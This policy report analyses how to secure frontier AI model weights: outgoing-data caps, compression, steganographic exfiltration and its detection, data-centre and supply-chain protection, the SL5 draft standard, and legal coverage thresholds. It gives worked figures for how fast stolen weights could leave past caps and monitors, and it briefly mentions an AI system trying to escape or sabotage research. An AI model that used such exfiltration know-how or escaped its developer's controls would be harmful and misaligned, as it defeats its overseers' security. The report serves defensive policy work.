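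An attempted break-in can prove that a system has a hole, but failure to get in proves little, and the result goes out of date with the next change to the system. Anthropic said that outside audits of its early design had led to important suggestions. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls in 2025, but readers can't tell much about security from that number unless they also know how many exceptions there are.

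### A limit on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data can work even after an intruder has taken over the servers, because the weights are so large. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 100 megabits a second can send in about 22 hours. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the same copy takes 1,000 days. The thief would have to stay hidden for almost three years, and the model would be well out of date by then.

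A popular service, however, has to send out far more than that. If it produces a million tokens a second at four bytes each, it emits about 346 gigabytes a day. A cap at that level would not inconvenience customers, but it would let a full copy of the weights out in about three days. RAND suggests a hardware cap at SL4 of perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For this model that is 50 gigabytes, which the service would send out in about three and a half hours.

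RAND recorded a heated dispute among experts over caps on outgoing data. Some thought caps were extremely useful and would hardly be noticed by legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each view makes sense for a different kind of cluster. A very low cap can work for a cluster that only trains models, because it doesn't serve the public, but not for one that serves millions of people.

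A developer should therefore set a separate cap for each cluster, based on how much data it has to send. It can also split the public service across clusters. If 100 clusters share the example's traffic equally, each sends about 3.5 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controls one of them needs about 290 days to steal the weights. But a thief who controls all 100 can send a different hundredth of the weights from each, and again have the whole model in three days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger with 10,000 servers. Separate caps therefore help only if breaking into one cluster does not give access to the others, and someone still has to monitor the total data leaving all the clusters.

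Outgoing data is harder to limit when users also generate images and audio. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who generates ten pages of text and one image a day receives about 50 times as much data as a user who generates only the text. One remedy is to generate images on separate machines that do not hold the language model's weights, and to tightly limit the data that can pass between those machines and the ones that do.

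Anthropic announced caps of this kind in May 2025, calling them preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken through much of its other security would still find it very hard to get the weights out undetected. Work on the caps had already required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic did not give a figure for the cap, so outsiders cannot tell whether copying the weights would take days or years.

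### Compression on both sides

A developer can lower the cap without cutting off customers if it compresses the text. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes two data centres, an inner one that holds the valuable model and an outer one that serves customers. Both also hold a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The weaker model can predict most of the stronger one's output, so the inner centre sends only the corrections. In a small experiment this took less than one bit per token, compared with 32 bits in the example above. At one bit per token, the service's traffic falls from 346 gigabytes a day to about 11.

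In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model put ten yes-or-no questions about each problem to a large model and then revise its own answer, so only ten bits per problem had to leave the large model's servers. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had first failed but a larger model could solve. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38 per cent of such problems. The paper suggests setting the strictest caps on outgoing data for the most capable models and limiting their outside communication to yes-or-no answers of this kind.

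These results are less impressive than they look. On the easier tests, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from checking its work. The large model was also given the correct answer before it replied, which would not happen in real use.

Thieves can also compress the weights they steal. RAND noted in 2024 that models still work decently at four bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress a model more aggressively than a company that has to run the compressed version, because the thief can repair the damage with extra training. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to about one bit per weight, and after the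 extra training its score on a general knowledge test had fallen only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent.

It is unknown whether this works on frontier models. The score of a model with seven billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent when it was compressed to about one and a half bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth of the repair training. The paper suggests that larger models may compress even better, but it bases this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on tests of a repaired model.

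For the one-trillion-weight model, the two kinds of compression combine as follows:

| What the thief copies | Cap of 346 GB a day (plain text) | Cap of 10.8 GB a day (compressed text) | Cap of 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight (1,000 GB) | 2.9 days | 93 days | 1,000 days |
| Four bits per weight (500 GB) | 1.4 days | 46 days | 500 days |
| One bit per weight (125 GB) | 9 hours | 12 days | 125 days |

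A developer should therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief. A rule that sets the cap as a share of the original file's size would be too loose by whatever factor a thief can compress the file.

The table also assumes that the thief can use the whole allowance. Customers would notice if their answers turned into gibberish, so the thief has to hide the stolen data inside normal-looking text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to detect this hidden data. A model chooses each token partly at random, but if the random numbers come from a known starting point, a separate trusted machine can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same text. On the largest model tested, with 30 billion weights, this check left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic usable by a thief. By the paper's estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model would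 then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The same slowdown would increase the table's worst case from nine hours to about ten weeks. The check works only if the intruder does not also control the trusted machine. Both this paper and the one on ten-bit answers have co-authors at Anthropic, but they describe research, not the company's own defences.

Slowing a theft down helps partly because each extra day is another chance to notice it. If the daily chance of detection is p and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of 0.1 per cent. By their figures, stealing an uncompressed model of 1.8 trillion weights through a text service would take about 6,000 days and succeed about once in 400 attempts. Compressing the copy to a thirty-second of its size would cut the time to 188 days and raise the success rate to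 83 per cent. If better monitoring raised the daily chance of detection to 2 per cent, theft of the compressed copy would succeed only about once in 45 attempts. The detection rates are guesses, and the formula ignores that a faster thief is easier to spot. Still, the calculation shows that without good monitoring, a cap on outgoing data may only delay the loss.

A Redwood Research author gave the idea about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could take the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance of being at least a useful line of defence. RAND warned that caps might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous, because a small file can fit under almost any limit. A cap also does not stop an intruder from using the model inside the developer's data centre, or someone from carrying the weights out of the building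 on a drive.

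## Protecting the buildings, hardware and supply chain

Someone who can open the machines holding the weights, or who tampered with the hardware before delivery, may be able to get around access rules, encryption and caps on outgoing data. Physical access also allows sabotage. A state that cannot copy a rival's model may try to delay the rival instead, and it can cut the power without going near the weights. Thiergart expects this danger to grow as AI takes over more of AI research, because even a short interruption at that stage might leave a developer permanently behind.

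### Buildings and staff

Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each repair gives a technician with tools access to a machine that may hold weights. The technician could remove a drive, attach a device that reads memory, or fit an altered part. Operators can reduce this risk by vetting maintenance staff, escorting contractors, requiring two people in the room and checking what goes in and out.

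Not every operator has the staff for this. The Uptime Institute's *Data Center Security Survey 2025*, with more than 980 respondents, found that fewer than half of data-centre operators had a dedicated cybersecurity team. The survey covers data centres of all kinds, and the largest cloud companies are probably better staffed, but AI developers also rent from smaller firms.

An attacker may be able to steal secrets without entering the building. Chips draw power and give off faint radio signals in patterns that depend on what they are computing, and measuring those patterns can sometimes reveal secrets such as encryption keys. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, describes today's AI hardware as probably poorly defended against this. Independent researchers find it hard to check the hardware's defenses because the designs are proprietary.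 The usual countermeasures are metal shielding and power-line filters.

### Servers, chips and their suppliers

Most servers contain a small extra computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works even when the server is switched off, and it can replace firmware, the built-in software that starts before the operating system. An intruder who controls it can therefore keep access to the server after the operator wipes it and reinstalls everything. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres.

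The main defences are to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and to put these controllers on a separate, closely guarded network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating that network as the most privileged in the building, because a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster.

A signature does not protect against an attacker who works inside the manufacturer. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's management controllers. They infer from the company's importance that Chinese intelligence is probably targeting it. They also say that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage.

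Sources disagree about how far a buyer can protect itself. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. Thiergart thinks there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States and wants other controls to compensate.

Compensating controls are more promising against theft than the official's remark suggests, because an altered part on an isolated network has nowhere to send the weights. Isolation helps much less against sabotage, since a part designed to fail on a certain date needs no connection. Spare parts and a choice of suppliers are more useful for that threat.

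### Networks, power and cooling

Developers have begun to train a single model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables, and warn that attackers can intercept traffic on such links. Encryption protects the data on the cable.

Network traffic inside the building is hard to secure because there is so much of it. Companies normally inspect traffic with devices on their networks, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks between AI chips have no points where such inspection could happen. The chips therefore have to encrypt what they send, and the operator has to monitor the edge of the cluster instead.

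Power and cooling systems depend on industrial controllers and large, exposed equipment. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators. One of the operators said that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. Many critical parts are on back order for years.

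The published report leaves out the method, so outsiders cannot check the figure. If the figure is roughly right, the operator's other remark, that simple and cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, matters more for a legislator. Nobody had required those additions, and a law that mentions only the theft of weights still would not, because the attacker takes nothing.

### The SL5 standard

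*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft dated March and published in May, is the most ambitious attempt to turn such measures into a standard. It describes a site built to SL5, RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort started in March 2025 and hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its technical group has about 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse it. Their involvement makes the requirements more likely to be workable, but some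 contributors work for companies that a law based on the draft would bind.

Besides weights, the draft protects research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model, and the model's output. It aims to prevent tampering and interruption as well as theft. Its main case is a company close to automating AI research, for which using a model internally is worth more than selling access to it.

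The design has two layers of isolation. The outer network, where staff do research, has no connection to the outside world. It contains "Weight Enclaves", the only places where software can access the weights directly. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and its hardware limits how much data can leave. All of this equipment sits in "Red Zones", which are rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices, and no windows except those that safety codes require.

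The requirements take the form of an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill. One control, for example, restricts unescorted access to a facility to people with an authorisation of the organisation's choosing. The overlay fills that blank with the highest of five private clearance levels and adds that two authorised people must always be present. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and can see at once what is new. The draft has 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families:

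| Family | Controls | Main additions for SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people approve sensitive operations on weights; outside data waits in a separate area for screening |
| Configuration management | 1 | Enclaves run only approved, signed software |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity to each other before exchanging data |
| Physical protection | 3 | Interlocking doors, shielding, escorts for everyone below the top clearance |
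| Programme management | 1 | An insider threat programme that monitors people more closely as their access increases |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five sensitivity levels, each with its own vetting and contract terms |
| Acquisition | 5 | Contracts that specify security features before the chip's design is final |
| Supply chain | 9 | Supplier reviews, physical inspections, tests on a sample of chips |
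| Communications protection | 11 | Isolation, caps on outgoing data, encryption between chips and between sites |
| System integrity | 5 | Chips that reject unsigned code; screening for poisoned training data |

The catalogue has no direct equivalent for buildings, so the draft borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The racks in an enclave need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it.

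The draft's personnel rules are a compromise. Thiergart argued in 2025 that US government clearances are too slow for AI companies, that many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The draft therefore creates private clearances and lets staff work from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. It requires the company to rescreen people at the top level every 13 months, rather than the six RAND suggested for SL3, but with intensive monitoring in between.

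The draft starts with whatever takes longest to obtain. A chip maker has to include security features before it finalises the design, and builders have to put shielding into the walls, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 cannot buy either quickly. The task force's target date is now 2028 or 2029, after which a developer should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

### What the draft leaves out

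Because of that focus, the draft omits most of the ordinary controls a secure site also needs. Later versions are meant to build on the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that hold secret data. The draft also has no measures aimed specifically at an AI system that tries to escape or sabotage research, although many of the draft's controls would hinder such a system.

A bigger omission is RAND's exception for serving users, which the draft drops. The public cannot reach anything on the draft's network, so a statute that applied the draft to a model on general sale would take the model off the market.

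It would also disrupt training. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another. Any transfer above the cap has to travel on an encrypted drive. Microsoft's linked data centres could not operate under these rules. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates once a day by courier, but they concede that training across sites may be infeasible. They ask for evidence on whether encryption devices could make long-distance links safe enough.

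Several requirements depend on technology or powers that companies lack. The draft calls for AI chips that, unlike Nvidia's Blackwell, do not rely on the server's main processor for protection, but such chips may not arrive in time. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Private vetting may be too weak without government help. Close monitoring of staff may not be feasible in California and Illinois because of those states' privacy laws.

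A legislator would have to change two other features of the draft. It lets the company decide which models need SL5, and it lets the company's own head of security or site manager certify the building. Self-certification, which the draft lists as an open question, is a reasonable start for a voluntary standard, but as a legal test it would leave the regulator relying entirely on the company's own assurance.

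### When the developer rents the building

A developer that rents computing power controls only part of the security around its model weights. The cloud company usually chooses the hardware, installs the firmware, employs the technicians and runs the power and cooling. The developer decides who may use the weights, writes the software that handles them and vets its own researchers. Both companies need to be involved in managing encryption keys, monitoring and responding to a break-in.

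Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way problem of trust, in which users want to keep their data private, the model owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from its own tenants. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein says that the NIST draft treats security as a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on the operator's obligations.

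At present, contracts largely determine who is responsible for which security measures. Harris and Harris found that operators typically follow the security requirements in their customers' contracts rather than a common set of good practices. A developer that buys billions of dollars' worth of computing can insist on strict terms, while a smaller one has to accept what the cloud company offers.

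The EU AI Act's security duty covers a model's physical infrastructure but applies only to the developer, which the Act calls the provider. If a cloud technician steals the weights, the regulator can act under that duty against the developer but not the cloud company. The developer may argue that its protection was adequate because it chose a reputable host. It can claim damages from the cloud company only if their contract promised the security control that was missing, and cloud contracts commonly limit damages to about a year's fees, whatever harm the stolen model does.

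A legislature could impose security duties on both the AI developer and the data centre that holds its model weights. EU data protection law already imposes such duties on the company that decides how to use personal data and on any company that processes the data for it. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes sanctions for developers and data centres according to their culpability.

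Binding both the developer and the cloud company is the better rule for anything that only the cloud company can fix, such as how it vets its technicians. The developer would have to tell the cloud company which servers hold a frontier model, because the cloud company may not know. The SL5 draft shows how to extend the duty further down the supply chain, by having each contractor pass its security requirements on to its subcontractors.

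### General data-centre rules

Some cloud and data-centre companies already have security duties that have nothing to do with AI.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | What it misses for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Medium and large providers of cloud and data-centre services, among others | Measures proportionate to the risk, including supply-chain and staff security; a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident | Sets no grade of attacker; its data-centre category excludes companies' in-house sites |
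| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK), as introduced in November 2025 | Data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for itself | Similar risk-based duties and 24-hour notice | Sets no grade of attacker; does not reach UK developers' weights in data centres abroad |
| FedRAMP High (US) | Cloud services that handle federal agencies' most sensitive unclassified data | More than 400 controls from SP 800-53, with an outside assessment | Applies only to services for government, so a training cluster can fall outside it |
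| Directive 705 (US) | Rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence | Secure construction, alarms, access control and government accreditation | Applies only to classified information; has no rules for AI chips |

NIS2 and the UK bill have the widest reach, and both are backed by fines. For the most important companies, NIS2 sets maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the UK bill goes up to £17 million or 4 per cent. Both also place duties directly on data centre operators, which the AI Act does not. In the EU, NIS2 and the AI Act together cover both the developer and its host. But the terms "proportionate to the risk" and "adequate" leave the operator to decide which attackers to plan for.

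FedRAMP High is much more specific, but its controls come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue for ordinary computer systems. The Foundation for American Innovation compared SP 800-53 and other widely used standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It found that the standards are sound for the environments they were written for, but do not treat weights and checkpoints as a distinct kind of critical data. They also lack common terms for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run, and outside classified settings they rarely require enough protection against emissions that could leak data. Like the task force, the foundation proposes an overlay to fill these gaps.

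Several such documents are being drafted. NIST is preparing its own AI overlays for SP 800-53, which cover model weights. Speakers at a July 2026 workshop presented the SL5 overlay, an SL3 standard from RAND and a framework for AI data centres from NIST's AI centre (agenda in NIST 2026). Guo and Tomlinson's draft, published the same month, covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project.

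All of these are voluntary for private companies. Wiley Rein points out that NIST's documents often become binding later, when agencies write them into procurement rules, as happened with SP 800-53 and FedRAMP. Such rules would apply to the large cloud companies, which sell to the government, sooner than to developers that do not sell to it.

### Cost, lead time and conversion

Published cost estimates are rough and measure different things. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for at least $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences by 2030. Nevo estimates that building and securing full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Legislators cannot work out from either figure how much SL5 would add to the price of a data centre that a company already planned to build.

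Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined attack by the most capable states. A facility limited to some of those uses looks feasible now, however. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, with strict partitions and links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND says builders could start with proven technology.

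Designing a data centre to resist state attackers makes it less flexible. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) list the choices such a design involves: fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, few people on site, and users who can tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would not suit a chatbot with millions of users or a laboratory that changes its software every day.

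Converting existing sites is harder. Edouard Harris, one of the Gladstone authors, told Perrigo in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" because nobody could bring them up to the necessary level of security. IAPS makes the milder claim that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only option. Nevo wants the government to study which commercial and public sites are worth converting.

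How easily an operator can add security later probably differs by component. An operator can add guards, spare parts, interlocking doors and a separate management network to a working site. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes enclosures for AI chips that would reveal tampering and that operators could fit in existing data centres within one to three years. Operators can install better chips when they next replace the old ones. Adding shielded walls or moving to a defensible location is much harder once the site is built.

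Prototypes could settle some of these questions cheaply. Harris and Harris suggest starting with a single chip or a group of eight, having experts attack it, and fixing the faults before building anything larger. Nevo proposes small pilot sites that would run models but not train them. In an emergency, these sites could take in a model whose developer found it to be dangerous after training.

Most sites therefore could not meet a short deadline for SL5, however large the fine. A legislature could more realistically require the cheaper measures at every site now and require new buildings to leave room for the rest, including the shielding. That would raise construction costs before anyone knows whether SL5 will be necessary, but companies are building at record speed and may be unable to convert the sites they finish without that room.

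## Which models must be protected, how well, and for how long

Shielded rooms and isolated networks cost too much to use for every AI model, and most models do not need them. A thief gains little from a translation model and almost nothing from a model that anyone can already download. A legislature therefore has to decide which models the duty covers, when it ends, and whether some models need more protection than others.

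### Where to draw the boundary

Many of the laws use the amount of computation in training as a starting point for deciding which models they cover. This is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the total as six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

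A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and have security in place before there are weights to steal. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The chairs who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice had assumed that the duties would bind about 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest it, or also considering capabilities.

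Raising the threshold creates the opposite problem, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed keeps halving about every eight months, as in the past, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about an eighth of that in two years. A threshold raised to exclude ordinary models would then also exclude some dangerous ones.

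A test based on revenue or spending identifies companies that can afford security. California, for example, imposes some duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test misses a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing yet. A spending test would catch it, but neither test measures how dangerous the model is. Smaller companies can reasonably be given less paperwork, but they should not be excused from guarding a dangerous model, since thieves will look for the least protected copy. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lets smaller companies write less detailed reports, but its security commitment has no exception for size.

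Measured capability comes closest to what legislators worry about, but testers need a working model, so the weights already exist when the results arrive. Results also vary with the test. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched a February 2026 model on short hacking tasks but only a November 2025 model on long simulated attacks. A legal threshold between those two levels would cover GLM-5.2 if regulators used the short tasks but not if they used the long attacks.

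Officials can also name models individually, but only those they know about. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality and so disabled both models worldwide. The order was an export control, not a security duty, but it shows how quickly a government can act against a named model and how much disruption a hasty order can cause.

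These criteria work better together than alone. The law can cover a developer early, based on the computation it plans to use, and then set the level of protection based on test results. Designation can cover a model that the computation threshold would otherwise miss because it needed unusually little computation, provided the developer can appeal.

### Internal models, checkpoints and retrained versions

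The duty to secure weights should cover models for internal use, because a duty that starts when a model goes on sale would miss some of the most valuable weights. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5. Its staff were using the more capable one heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A spy would want that model more than any the company sells. The EU's Code applies its security commitment along the "entire model lifecycle".

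Checkpoints are a harder case. If a developer plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady pace over 100 days, the run passes the EU's threshold on day 10, but the developer cannot move it to a more secure building the same day. A threshold based on planned computation avoids this problem because it applies from the start of the run. It also covers some early checkpoints that are of little use to a thief, who would still have to pay for most of the training. Protecting these checkpoints costs the developer little, because they sit on the same machines as the later ones.

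A developer can retrain a finished model with a tiny fraction of the original computation. If the law counts only the new computation, every adapted version falls below the threshold, even though its weights still contain nearly everything the original training put there. The law should count the computation from all stages of training and also cover compressed copies. Computation is a poor guide for a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers, and testing what the smaller model can do is more reliable.

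Under the EU's Code, a company that modifies someone else's model need only document the modification. That limit is fair for documentation but would make no sense for security, because a thief who takes the modified model gets the whole model.

### Matching the security to the capability

A law or company policy can tie protection to capability by requiring the developer of any model that can do X to be able to stop attackers of grade Y. The drafter should choose Y based on who would gain from stealing the model. A model that helps amateurs make a known biological weapon is most dangerous in the hands of criminals and terrorists, since a state with its own weapons programme already has the experts. A model that can automate AI research is most useful to a state or large company with the chips to run it. By this logic, the first model needs at least SL3, RAND's security level for stopping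 crime syndicates and insiders, and the second needs SL4 or SL5.

The leading developers have written rules of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out security standards called ASL-3 and ASL-4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has capability levels called High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) refers directly to RAND's security levels.

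| Developer | Capability that triggers the tier | Protection | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Significant help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training | ASL-3, against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders | States that target the company; "sophisticated" insiders |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least ASL-4, against states | Not yet specified |
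| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: for example, helping novices make known biological or chemical threats, or automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Controls that meet a "High" standard | The tier names no attackers |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Critical: for example, helping experts create highly dangerous new biological threats | No standard yet, so development has to stop until there is one | Not yet specified |
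| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or severe cyberattacks | SL2 | Crime syndicates, insiders and states |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI progress well above its historical rate | SL3 | States |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Automating the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | SL4 | The most capable states' top priorities |

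Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reserve their strictest security tier for more advanced capabilities, but they disagree about how well to protect models that could help with weapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 fits the danger of these models better than Google DeepMind's SL2, which does not cover the criminal groups most likely to misuse them. OpenAI's High tier is the hardest to judge from outside because it is unclear which thieves its controls should stop.

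These tiers have also been easy to change. In version 2.2, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. That version took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company announced its first use of ASL-3 for a model. The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own commitments include a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two roadmap goals and replaced one of them with more detailed ones.

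The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for its decisions but also decides whether the argument is good. Risk reports can adapt to new threats faster than a fixed tier can, and outside reviewers may catch a weak argument. But an outsider can tell much more easily whether the company has broken a promise to meet a fixed tier than a promise to make a good argument.

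Competition has shaped all three policies. Google DeepMind describes its levels as recommendations for the field and says its own adoption depends partly on what others do. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Any conditional rule has a timing problem, because a test can reveal a dangerous capability in a week, but building a facility that meets SL4 or SL5 takes years. The EU's Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A legislator could also require companies to start construction based on that forecast, then move the model into the facility based on the test result.

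### When an open model ends the duty

Under the EU's Code, a model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief could simply download the better model. For other models, the commitment lasts until the developer securely deletes the weights or they become available for download.

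*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability. Fable 5 was the first to score 323, on about 9 June 2026, and Fable 5.1 was the first to score 337, on about 1 September. On 4 November the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also scored 337. If general ability is what counts, Fable 5 became exempt that day at the latest, after 148 days on the market. Fable 5.1 remained covered because Kimi matched its score but did not exceed it.

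The answer is less clear for hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, so in hacking those weights were not clearly inferior to Kimi's, and the exemption might not apply. The exemption does not specify which comparison counts, but the Code calls for interpretation in light of systemic risk, which favours comparing each dangerous capability separately. A model that is worse at essays but better at designing pathogens than any open model should stay protected.

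The exemption has other consequences that a legislator might not want. A company in China can end the security commitment of a company in California by publishing a better model. The text also does not require a release to be lawful, so if a thief posted a leading model online, the commitment would end for that model and every weaker one. And the exemption removes protection against tampering as well as theft, although an older model may still serve millions of people. A better version would lift only the controls against copying and keep those against tampering.

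### How long the lead lasts

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models differ by a factor of three. Raschka estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists that result and several others, including a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, made its own comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

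| Comparison | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General ability, American open models only, December 2026 (Raschka) | 6 months |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| General ability of GLM-5.2, July 2026 (CAISI) | 6 months |
| Hacking ability of GLM-5.2, July 2026 (CAISI) | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 months |
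| Long simulated attacks, July 2026 (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| Various abilities, public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Various abilities, private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

If these gaps stayed constant, a model released on 1 January would lose its protection in early April by Raschka's measure, in July by Barry's, and between September and November on the private tests. Epoch AI found a longer gap in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, so a legislator cannot assume that one kind of test is stricter. Private tests are probably the safer choice for a legal rule, because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen.

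The gap on a given day also understates how long the duty lasts. Open models are released at intervals, so the gap grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind a month later. Fable 5 was on sale for 148 days before Kimi overtook it. If its developer had also trained it for three months and used it internally for two (both figures are invented), protection would have lasted about ten months, half of that before the public could use the model.

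### Is a short lead worth protecting?

Sceptics argue that if anyone can download an equally capable model three months from now, a theft brings the danger forward by three months at most, and strong security is a lot of effort for that delay. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes a related argument about restricting who may use Mythos. Uren takes a warning from the English-speaking countries' cybersecurity agencies to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking tools out of malicious hands.

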